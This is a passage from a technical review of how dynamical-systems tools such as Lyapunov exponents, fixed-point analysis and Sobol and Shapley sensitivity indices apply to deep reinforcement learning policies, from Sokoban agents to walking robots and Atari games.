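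*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the plan arises. In 59 of the 96 channels, high activity on a square means a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

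They tested this account by interfering with the agent's memory. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%. By changing the activity in the channels for box movements, they made the agent take a different action of their choice in 86.3% of attempts.

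In their most striking test, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, because longer paths could now persist in its memory. Sensitivity analysis aims for this kind of predictable change in behaviour from a change in one parameter. But they chose which weights to scale by understanding what the weights do, and an eigenvalue derivative for each weight would not have shown which ones belong together.

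The explanation is incomplete because twenty-one channels have no clear meaning. The detailed analysis also covers just one trained network, although the main patterns recurred in four others. Sokoban makes the network easier to interpret because the memory has the same layout as the board. A walking robot has no such map to compare with the hidden state.

A fixed-point search might still help here. The board does not change while the agent waits, so the agent's input is constant, and a finished plan should be close to a fixed point of the memory. The eigenvalues at that point would indicate how firmly the agent holds to its plan.

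### Policies without a fixed-size memory

Many recent policies use transformers, which use earlier observations directly instead of summarising them in a hidden state. In their survey, Al Mubasher and Awad note that a transformer in use can be described as a recurrent system. But its stored record normally grows with every observation. A state of 500 numbers cannot equal a next state of 510, so the fixed-point equation $F(h, x) = h$ has no meaning.

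If the policy uses only the last $n$ observations, its state is a list of those observations and again has a fixed size. Each new observation enters the list and the oldest drops out, so after $n$ steps of constant input the list contains $n$ identical observations, whatever it contained before. Every such policy therefore has exactly one fixed point for each constant input, and all the eigenvalues there are zero. This holds for both trained and random transformers, so a search for fixed points in the memory alone would reveal nothing about what the policy has learned.

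The analysis has to include the environment, so the state of the closed loop consists of the environment's variables and the stored observations. The Jacobian also contains the derivatives of the action with respect to each stored observation. For a robot with 20 state variables and a policy that stores 50 observations of 20 numbers each, the Jacobian has 1,020 rows. A computer can easily find its eigenvalues, which are meaningful at a resting state such as standing still. A repeated stride would require Floquet multipliers instead.

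## Are deep policies stable or chaotic when the task has many dimensions?

Eigenvalues describe how a system behaves near a resting state, and Floquet multipliers describe how it behaves near a motion that repeats exactly. A simulated walking robot with 18 state variables may neither come to rest nor repeat exactly, because its stride can keep varying for as long as it walks. Lyapunov exponents apply to any trajectory, so they are the natural tool for simulated bodies with many state variables.

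### How to measure the growth of a disturbance

Start two copies of the same closed loop from almost the same state and call their states $x_t$ and $\hat x_t$. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\hat x_0 \to x_0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\hat x_t - x_t\|}{\|\hat x_0 - x_0\|}.$$

If the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$, is 0.1 per step, the gap between two nearby trajectories grows tenfold every 23 steps. At a fixed point, $\lambda_1$ is the logarithm of the Jacobian's spectral radius, and on a limit cycle it is the largest Floquet exponent.

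A system with $n$ variables has $n$ exponents, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$, which together form its spectrum. The system stretches a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid whose longest axis grows like $e^{\lambda_1 t}$ and whose volume grows like $e^{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)t}$.

The usual way to estimate the spectrum is a method Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. It follows one small disturbance for each state variable, all starting perpendicular to one another. Without correction, they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth, so every few steps the method makes them perpendicular again and resets their lengths. Suppose that after ten steps two disturbances of length 1 have become $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 0.2)$. The first has tripled in length. Removing the part of the second that lies along the first leaves $(0, 0.2)$, a fifth of the original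 length. This round contributes $\ln 3/10 \approx 0.11$ to the first exponent and $\ln 0.2/10 \approx -0.16$ to the second. Averaging these contributions over many rounds gives the estimates.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify systems by two signs.

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | stable |
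| positive | negative | chaotic |
| positive | positive | unstable |

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, the chaotic attractor. The signs alone don't prove chaos, so one also has to check that the motion stays bounded and irregular. For example, the one-neuron pendulum policy has a resting position at 15.7° with eigenvalues of 1.33 and −3.50. This would count as chaotic under the table's criteria, although a pendulum placed exactly there stands still.

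For a walking robot, the lowest possible value of the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, because a steady gait is a limit cycle and one Floquet multiplier of a limit cycle is always 1. If the policy doesn't observe the robot's position along the track, that position gives a second zero exponent, because a robot that starts a centimetre ahead stays a centimetre ahead.

### Seven control tasks

Young and Pugeault measured the exponents of trained policies on seven simulated tasks. Three of the tasks have four state variables each (moving a point mass to a target, and two tasks with a pole on a cart). The other four have 18 each (a two-legged walker standing, walking and running, and a cheetah running).

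They trained three agents per task with each of three algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC); TD3, a related method with a deterministic policy; and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on runs simulated by that model. For each agent, they applied disturbances of size $10^{-4}$ to 20 initial states, ran the loop for 1,000 steps and made the disturbances perpendicular again every ten steps.

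SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the point-mass and cart tasks, so small disturbances died out. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on the same tasks. It kept the pole up and earned a high reward, but the state kept wandering within a small region instead of settling. Dreamer V3 has a memory, so its closed loop has more than the four variables of the cart and pole. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. When the agent took no actions, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the policies' actions.

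In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction and ran the same SAC policy from each start. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps. The policy's total reward was high on average, but some of the nearly identical starts led to much lower totals.

A policy can be chaotic without failing. A walker whose steps vary unpredictably within a safe range may never fall, even though its Lyapunov exponent is positive. The practical danger is that the irregular motion sometimes brings the walker close to a fall, and nobody can predict when.

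Chaos also limits what a surrogate can do. For the Dreamer V3 walker, the exponent was 0.16 per step, so an error of $10^{-4}$ in a surrogate's starting state grows to 1 after about 57 steps. Making the starting state ten times more accurate extends the forecast by only 14 steps. A linear model whose trajectories stay bounded can't have a positive exponent, so no linear surrogate of finite size can reproduce this behaviour. A nonlinear surrogate could still reproduce the statistics of the motion, such as how often the torso drops below a certain height.

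### Penalising uncertain futures

Young and Pugeault then tried to make Dreamer V3 less chaotic. From each state, its learned model generates three possible futures. The new training loss adds a penalty for how much they differ,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big],$$

where $S_t$ contains the predicted states at step $t$ and $H_t$ the model's internal states. The penalty encourages the policy to choose actions whose consequences the model can predict.

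| Task | Reward, original | Reward, penalised | Exponent, original | Exponent, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

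The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. The reward changed little on most tasks.

They also added random noise to the observations on the six tasks other than the point mass. The penalised policies did better than the originals on four of these tasks and about equally well on the other two. But these gains don't match the changes in the exponent. Standing had by far the largest drop in exponent of the six but showed no clear gain under noise, while the cart-pole swing-up improved even though its exponent rose. The exponent measures the growth of very small disturbances, and the noise was not small. The penalty may help with noise for another reason, such as steering the agent away from states that its model predicts badly.

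### When the return becomes fractal

A positive exponent also affects training. Most algorithms for continuous control improve a policy by estimating the derivative of its expected return with respect to its weights. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) showed in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that this derivative may not exist in a chaotic system.

Suppose two runs start a distance $\delta$ apart. With an exponent of $\lambda$, the gap reaches a size of about 1 after $T \approx \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. From then on, the rewards of the two runs can be completely different, but discounting has reduced their weight to $\gamma^T$. The returns can therefore differ by about

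$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is called a Hölder exponent. If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, discounting shrinks the differences faster than the dynamics enlarge them, and the return changes at most in proportion to $\delta$. Above that threshold, $\alpha$ is less than 1, so this is no longer guaranteed, and a graph of the return can be fractal, meaning it stays jagged however far one zooms in. Wang and colleagues proved the same bound for small changes to the policy's weights.

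With the common discount rate of $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01 per step. An exponent of 0.05 gives $\alpha \approx 0.2$, so the weight change must be 32 times smaller to halve the guaranteed limit on the change in return. Every Dreamer V3 policy in the table above had an exponent over 0.01 before the penalty.

The bound describes the worst case. If the reward is the same in every state, the return is smooth no matter how chaotic the motion is. The result also strictly applies only to runs that never end. In a run of fixed length with smooth dynamics and rewards, the return always has a derivative, but that derivative may be too large to be useful. With an exponent of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, it could be of order $e^{(0.05 - 0.01)\times 1000}$, or about $10^{17}$.

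Wang and colleagues measured the smoothness of the return by adding random noise of different sizes to a network's weights. If the return is smooth, its variance should grow with the square of the noise size, which gives a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. The slope was 1.98 for the pendulum. For the acrobot, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The hopper's return was nearly a straight line at $\gamma = 0.8$ and jagged at $\gamma = 0.99$. These networks were small and had random weights, so the results describe the start of training better than its end.

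Deep policies still learn to walk, partly because many algorithms choose actions at random during training, which averages the return over many nearby trajectories and smooths its graph. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, compared three algorithms on four small chaotic systems. PPO, which uses random actions, needed about a fifth as much training as the other two, which always prefer the action with the highest estimated value, and it reached the best return on three of the four tasks. But Wang and colleagues gave an example in which the return loses its smoothness as the randomness shrinks to zero, and a policy often becomes less random as it improves.

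Rudd-Jones and colleagues also proved that the distribution of returns can change smoothly with the starting state even when the return from a single run does not. This helps only if the environment contains some noise, because in a deterministic and fully observed system their bound for the distribution is no better than the one for single runs.

### Mapping sensitivity over the state space

An exponent averaged over a long run does not show which states are dangerous. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the growth from one particular state over a fixed number of steps $T$:

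$$\sigma(x_0, T) = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\left\|\frac{\partial F^T}{\partial x}(x_0)\right\| .$$

A Lyapunov exponent measured over a finite number of steps includes temporary growth, so it can be positive in a stable system. The non-normal matrix discussed earlier, with both eigenvalues at 0.9, has a long-run exponent of −0.11 but a ten-step exponent of about 0.37.

On a map of these values, a ridge often marks the border between states that lead to different outcomes. For the one-neuron pendulum policy, one ridge should run along the edge of the upright position's basin if the window is long enough. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) presents such maps for vehicles that steer through moving fluids. The borders on those maps depended on how far ahead the controller planned and how heavily it was penalized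 for using its motors.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, use the maps to look for flaws that might not show up in the reward. In small grid worlds, a ridge of high values formed along walls and obstacles as the agent learned to avoid them. They also ran the policy from many starting states and counted where it ended up, to find places where agents get stuck. The first score is the sum of this count's peaks outside the goal, divided by its peak at the goal. The second gives less weight to peaks from which the agent later reaches the goal. In a world with a U-shaped trap, the trained agent scored 1.23 on the first measure and 0.07 on the second, so most of the apparent traps were places it passed through.

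Nasir and Zenati then tested three published policies for continuous control. The policies for a car on a hill and for the pendulum scored zero, with no traps. The policy for landing a small spacecraft scored 3.9 on both measures, and many simulated flights ended in one of two large regions away from the landing pad. They call this policy demonstrably unsafe.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The map varies only two of the lander's eight state variables, its horizontal and vertical position, and sets the other six to zero. Every flight on the map therefore starts upright and motionless somewhere in the air, whereas normal flights start near the top centre of the screen and are already moving. The policy may never reach many of the mapped states in normal flight. The flaw was also identified by counting end points, because the exponent map for this task was too noisy to show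 clear ridges. Nasir and Zenati report no returns or crash rates for the lander, so we don't know whether ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

The maps can also bound how far apart nearby states move. If no exponent in a convex region exceeds $\sigma_{\max}$, two states in that region that start less than $\epsilon\,e^{-\sigma_{\max}T}$ apart are still within $\epsilon$ of each other after $T$ steps. For the pendulum, with $\sigma_{\max} \approx 0.72$, $T = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this allows a starting difference of only $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The bound assumes growth by a factor of more than a million in one second. Without the motor, gravity would enlarge a small disturbance near the top only about a hundredfold in that time, so the bound is a poor guide to the policy's real safety margin. It also depends on exponents estimated at grid points, which could miss a higher value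 between them.

### Why policies with memory seemed to converge

The trained agents that Li and colleagues studied in mazes and simple video games had mostly negative exponents. The two results don't contradict each other, because both the tasks and the measurements differ.

If both copies of a maze agent finish an episode at the same step, the restart removes any difference in their positions and leaves only differences in memory. The walker runs for 1,000 steps without a restart, so an error in its joint angles persists unless the policy corrects it. A small change in memory also rarely changes the maze agent's move, while any change in the walker's observations slightly changes its motor commands.

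The exponents themselves are not on the same scale either. Li and colleagues average the logarithm of the gap's growth over $K = 1{,}000$ steps. In their formula the intermediate gaps cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0},$$

where $\delta_0$ and $\delta_K$ are the first and last gaps. If a gap starts at $10^{-4}$ and levels off at around 1, the formula gives 0.009, whether it took 50 steps or 900 to get there. Benettin's method avoids this by shrinking the disturbances again every few steps. The sign of Li and colleagues' exponent is still informative, but its size can't be compared with the walker's 0.16.

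The studies also compared trained policies with different untrained agents. Young and Pugeault used an agent that does nothing, and Li and colleagues used random networks. Measuring a random policy on the walker would show whether training made the walker's motion more or less chaotic.

An average exponent can also hide a few very sensitive moments. *UF-RNN* (2025) tracked the exponent of a recurrent network's predictions as a robot opened a door, and found that it peaked where the motion could continue in different ways, such as when the robot grasped the doorknob. An agent whose average exponent is negative could still be easy to disturb at such a point.

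### Dimension, contact or reward?

The walker and the cheetah have more state variables than the cart and pole, their feet hit the ground, and their rewards leave more of the motion unspecified. Any of these three differences could explain the chaos.

The number of dimensions alone does not explain whether a deep policy is stable or chaotic. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for trained policies on seven systems without contact or friction, from the start of an episode until the agent reached its goal.

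| System | State variables | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm, both joints motorised | 4 | −0.005 |
| Pendulum | 2 | −0.08 |
| Cart with one pole | 4 | −0.16 |
| Cart with two poles | 6 | 0.32 |
| Acrobot | 4 | 0.43 |
| Three-link acrobot | 6 | 0.62 |
| Cart with three poles | 8 | 0.81 |

The arm, the cart with one pole and the acrobot all have four state variables, but only the acrobot's exponent is positive. It has to swing two links upwards with one motor, whereas the arm moves horizontally and has a motor at each joint. Larger systems did tend to have higher exponents. Because the measurement stops at the goal, a positive value here describes a sensitive swing-up and does not establish chaos in the long run. (The exponents come from continuous-time equations, so their sizes are not comparable with the per-step values above.)

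The same results are evidence that chaos doesn't require contact, since nothing in these systems touches the ground. Contact doesn't make chaos inevitable either. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes stable four-legged walking as a limit cycle that includes foot impacts. To test whether a gait is stable, one records the state once per stride, for example whenever a particular foot lands, and checks the eigenvalues of the map from each recorded state to the next.

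The strongest evidence about the reward comes from Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, a follow-up on the walker and a humanoid. They first trained policies in the normal way with SAC and PPO. Then they ran each policy from 128 starting states and kept the run with the highest reward as a reference. Finally they continued training with a new reward,

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the agent's next observation and a target. To find the target, they look up the reference observation closest to the agent's current one and take the observation that follows it. With their choice of $\kappa$, the reward is 1 at the target and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The bodies, the physics and the contacts stayed the same.

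| Task | SAC, before | SAC, after | PPO, before | PPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Walker, walk | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Walker, run | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.064 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.206 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

For SAC, the exponents decreased by a factor of 8 to 56, and the original task reward stayed about the same or rose. The walking humanoid's reward rose from 920 to 940, partly because it fell over less often. After the extra training, the humanoid's exponent was no higher than the walker's, although the humanoid has many more joints.

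The remaining exponents may not indicate chaos. Two walkers with slightly different speeds drift apart in proportion to time, so the true exponent is zero, but an estimate over 1,000 steps would be about $\ln(1000)/1000 \approx 0.007$. All but one of the SAC values after training are below that.

The results for PPO are much weaker. Its exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and their average rose on the walking task. PPO also never learned to control the humanoid, scoring at most 84 out of 1,000, so its low exponents there probably come from the body lying on the ground.

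Young and Pugeault argue that chaos appears when the reward leaves some variables free. For the pole on a cart, a high reward requires nearly the whole system to stay in one place. The humanoid's walking reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so correcting an arm that swings differently doesn't increase it. This would also explain why the walker is chaotic even when its task is to stand, since that reward doesn't depend on the exact position of its legs. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show the reverse in a small system, the logistic map $x_{t+1} = (3.8 + a_t)\,x_t(1 - x_t)$, which is chaotic without control. Agents rewarded for keeping it close to its unstable fixed point learned to hold it there with small adjustments $a_t$.

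The reward is therefore the most likely main cause. Dimension probably contributes, because a larger body has more variables that a simple reward can leave unconstrained, and impacts may make the unconstrained motion diverge faster. But the same two researchers produced both the original finding and the follow-up, and the effect is clear for only one algorithm. Its policies also received extra training, so a fair comparison would give another group the same amount of extra training on the original reward.

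An experiment on a cart with a chain of poles could separate the three causes. One would train policies for chains of one to five poles, first with a reward that depends on every pole's angle and then with one that depends only on the height of the tip, and repeat both with a floor that the poles can hit. The exponents should be computed from the period after the swing-up. If the reward is the main cause, even long chains should stay stable when the reward depends on every angle, and even short ones should become chaotic when it depends only on the tip's height.

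## Does sensitivity analysis still work with thousands of inputs?

For a small policy, a short table of derivatives shows which inputs matter most, which Lyapunov exponents can't show. The one-neuron pendulum policy, $u = -2\tanh(3\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}\omega)$, has two inputs and therefore two derivatives in each state.

| Resting position | Change in torque per unit of angle | Change in torque per unit of velocity |
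|---|---|---|
| Upright | −6.0 | −1.33 |
| 15.7° from the top | −3.3 | −0.72 |
| 156.4° from the top | −0.000002 | −0.0000004 |

The policy responds strongly to a tilt near the top, but at 156° it barely responds to either input. An Atari agent typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and nobody can read a table that large in the same way.

### Local and global sensitivity

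Such a table is the policy's Jacobian, $J_\pi = \partial\pi/\partial x$, with a row for each number the policy outputs and a column for each input. Its largest singular value,

$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\|\delta\| = 1}\|J_\pi\,\delta\|,$$

is the largest change in the action per unit of change in the input, as long as the change is small. The $\delta$ that achieves it is the direction in which the policy is most sensitive. With a single output, $\sigma_1$ is just the length of the row, which for the upright pendulum is $\sqrt{6^2 + 1.33^2} \approx 6.15$. This number depends on the units. If the engineer measured the angle in degrees and left the velocity in radians per second, the first derivative would shrink to about −0.10 and the velocity would seem more important.

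These derivatives are easy to compute even for a large input, because one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all 28,224 pixels. But reading them one at a time is misleading. Suppose every derivative has a size of 0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.001 then changes the output by 0.00001, but changing every pixel by 0.001, each in the direction that raises the output, changes it by 0.28. Attackers use this effect to build adversarial perturbations, which make a network choose a different action through changes too small for a person to notice.

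Derivatives also describe only the neighbourhood of one state. Global sensitivity analysis covers wide ranges of inputs with variance-based indices. If the inputs $X_1, \dots, X_d$ are independent and $Y$ is the output, the first-order and total Sobol indices of input $i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

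where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. The first is the share of the variance that the input explains by itself. The second adds its part in every interaction with other inputs.

For the pendulum policy, suppose all angles and all velocities between −8 and 8 radians per second are equally likely. The first-order indices are then 0.68 for the angle and 0.12 for the velocity, and the total indices are 0.88 and 0.32. The remaining 20% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because the velocity makes little difference at angles where the motor is already at its limit.

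*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to estimate these indices. The method starts with two tables, each containing $N$ random samples of the model's $d$ inputs. For each input, it copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the same column from the second. Running the model on every row of all the tables takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations. With $N = 1{,}000$, the pendulum task in Gymnasium, which has three inputs (the angle's sine and cosine, and the velocity), needs 5,000 evaluations, while the Atari input needs about 28 million.

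The roughly 28 million evaluations would take about 47 minutes at 10,000 per second. (Interactions would be harder to analyze, since there are almost 400 million pairs of pixels.) Computing time alone would not rule out Sobol indices for an Atari agent. The assumption that the inputs are independent is a bigger obstacle.

### Pixels that change together

The pendulum already violates this assumption. As it returns to the top, its slow eigenvalue of −1 soon dominates, and the velocity in radians per second becomes almost exactly minus the angle in radians. In data from this phase, either input determines the other and therefore the action. Both first-order indices are 1, so they add up to 200%, while both total indices are 0. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that the variance has no unique split when inputs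 are dependent, so the indices can no longer be read as percentages.

Shapley effects, which come from game theory, restore percentages that add up to 100. Imagine learning the inputs one after another. Each new input raises the share of the variance that the known inputs explain, and its Shapley effect is the average increase over all possible orders:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[S(P_i \cup \{i\}) - S(P_i)\big], \qquad S(A) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_A]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

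where $P_i$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$. For the returning pendulum, whichever input comes first explains everything and the second adds nothing, so each has an effect of 0.5. Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, compared these effects with Sobol indices for correlated inputs, and found that a fitted substitute for an expensive model could supply precise estimates at a reasonable cost.

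The split can still assign an effect to an input the policy doesn't use. If the policy ignored velocity, the same data would give velocity an effect of 0.5, because velocity predicts the angle. Monteiro and colleagues list this as a known limitation, and also note that the split can't distinguish interaction between inputs from dependence between them.

In a game, the dependence between pixels is much stronger. A ball covers several neighbouring pixels that light up together, and four consecutive frames are nearly identical. Drawing each pixel independently would produce a paddle full of holes and scattered dots instead of a ball. The indices would then describe the network's behaviour on images that don't occur in play, and increasing $N$ would only measure that irrelevant behaviour more precisely.

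Fel and colleagues lay an 11-by-11 grid over an image and treat the 121 squares, rather than the pixels, as inputs. Each input sets how far its square fades to a uniform shade. The fading levels are independent by design, and with $N = 32$ the analysis takes $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ evaluations. On a coarser grid, the ranking of regions after 7,000 evaluations had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking after 10,000. They tested image and text classifiers, not policies. The partly faded images are also unnatural, so the method does more to reduce computation than to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

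Another option is to give the policy fewer inputs. In *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to correct coarse simulations of turbulent flow for the small eddies they can't resolve. Its inputs are the strength of the swirling motion at each length scale, between 15 and 127 numbers depending on the simulation, even though the largest simulation has a grid of 256 by 256 points. Sobol indices showed that the policy depended most on the largest scales, next on the smallest scales that the simulation resolves, and hardly at all on those in between.

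This pattern makes physical sense, because the largest scales hold most of the energy and the smallest scales exchange energy with the missing eddies. But neighbouring scales in a turbulent flow usually vary together, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The example shows that Sobol indices can be useful for a trained policy with over a hundred inputs, as long as each input has its own meaning.

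### Shapley values for agents

A Shapley effect describes an input's importance over a range of states. Shapley values apply the same averaging to a single decision. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers who use SHAP, a popular way to approximate Shapley values, typically compute them for every state in an episode or a set of episodes.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three things to explain: the agent's choice of action, its expected return, and its own prediction of that return. To measure an input's influence on the action, they hide the input and average the policy's action probabilities over those states the agent visits that match the remaining inputs. This avoids the unnatural images that masks produce.

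Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the inputs, and 36 inputs have almost 69 billion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train one network to estimate the result of hiding any subset and another to predict the Shapley values directly. They tested this on versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training took about the same number of updates for versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs.

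The largest version has at least 280 billion states, so nobody could check the accuracy there. One example looked plausible because recent guesses influenced the agent's next letter and empty rows on the board did not. Beechey and Şimşek say that continuous states are harder, because recorded experience covers a high-dimensional space only sparsely. Few recorded frames match any given part of an Atari screen, so the averages over matching states would be poor. Thirty-six inputs is many more than a pendulum has, but far fewer than the 28,224 in Atari.

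### Unstable directions in Atari agents

Local analysis can handle all 28,224 inputs if it looks for a few important directions instead of ranking pixels. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents in four Atari games. These agents estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$ and choose the action with the highest value, $a^*$. Turning the values into probabilities $\pi(s,a)$ gives a smooth measure of how close the agent is to changing its mind:

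$$J(s, s') = -\log \pi\big(s', a^*(s)\big).$$

It rises as a changed image $s'$ makes the original choice less attractive. For each state $s_i$ of a run, Korkmaz computes the gradient $g_i$ of $J$ with respect to $s'$ at $s' = s_i$, which is the change to the image that most quickly undermines the choice. The next step combines these gradients into

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

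The eigenvector $G$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction that best matches the gradients over the run. It has one entry per input, so one can display it as an image. In Pong, it highlighted the area where the agent's paddle moves up and down. The gradients are largest when two actions are nearly tied and near zero when the agent is confident, so $G$ mostly reflects the close decisions.

To compare two runs, Korkmaz measures how well the direction $G'$ from one run fits the gradients of the other:

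$$\Lambda = \frac{G'^{\top} L\, G'}{G^{\top} L\, G}.$$

A value of 1 means that $G'$ fits as well as the run's own best direction, and 0 means that it doesn't fit at all.

| Second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Image compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
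| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In three of the games, the direction is similar from one normal run to the next, so the agent has a persistent weakness rather than a separate one in every state. In Pong the agreement is only 0.49, which makes the other Pong values harder to interpret. Most changes to the images changed the direction, so an engineer who mapped an agent's weaknesses under normal conditions would know little about those it has when the camera is blurred.

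Part of this effect may arise because rotating the screen moves each object to different pixels, which would change the direction even if the agent were still sensitive to the same objects. The quotient also compares runs only along their leading directions. It doesn't measure how much of the total sensitivity those directions account for, and the rest could be spread over thousands of other directions.

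Korkmaz also examined agents trained to resist attacks. Their training adds a penalty whenever a small change to the image could make another action look better than the current choice. These agents still had unstable directions, but they were concentrated in small, separate areas of the screen, away from those of normally trained agents. A test built around the old weaknesses could therefore miss the new ones. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the attack-resistant agents' sensitivity also varied much more from moment to moment than that of the normal agents. The comparison uses standardised gradients, so it doesn't establish that their sensitivity is higher overall.

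### Saliency maps and their tests

The most common form of sensitivity analysis for image-based agents is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect the agent's output. A Jacobian saliency map shows the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, extending the pendulum's table to images. Perturbation maps show how the output changes when a small region is blurred, and object maps show how it changes when a whole object is painted over.

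In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used these maps. Only three had any further experimental support. For most of the others, researchers had started from a highlighted region and inferred what the agent must have learned.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such inferences using versions of Atari games that let an experimenter edit the game's state, which, unlike blurring, produces realistic screens. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball score quickly from behind. Saliency maps often light up around the gap, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim for it. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left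 and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended on the gap's location.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier. But the score's saliency over time stayed nearly the same, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). In the third test, the maps seemed to highlight enemies as they came closer, but moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

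These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they can't establish how often such explanations fail. The maps correctly highlighted the score as an influence on the agent, as the drop in reward confirmed, but they didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do the most harm. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

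### From one action to the whole run

A saliency map describes one action, whereas the reward in Amidar depends on hundreds of them. In a smooth system without noise, the chain rule connects the two. If $R$ is the sum of the rewards $r(x_t)$ over a run, then

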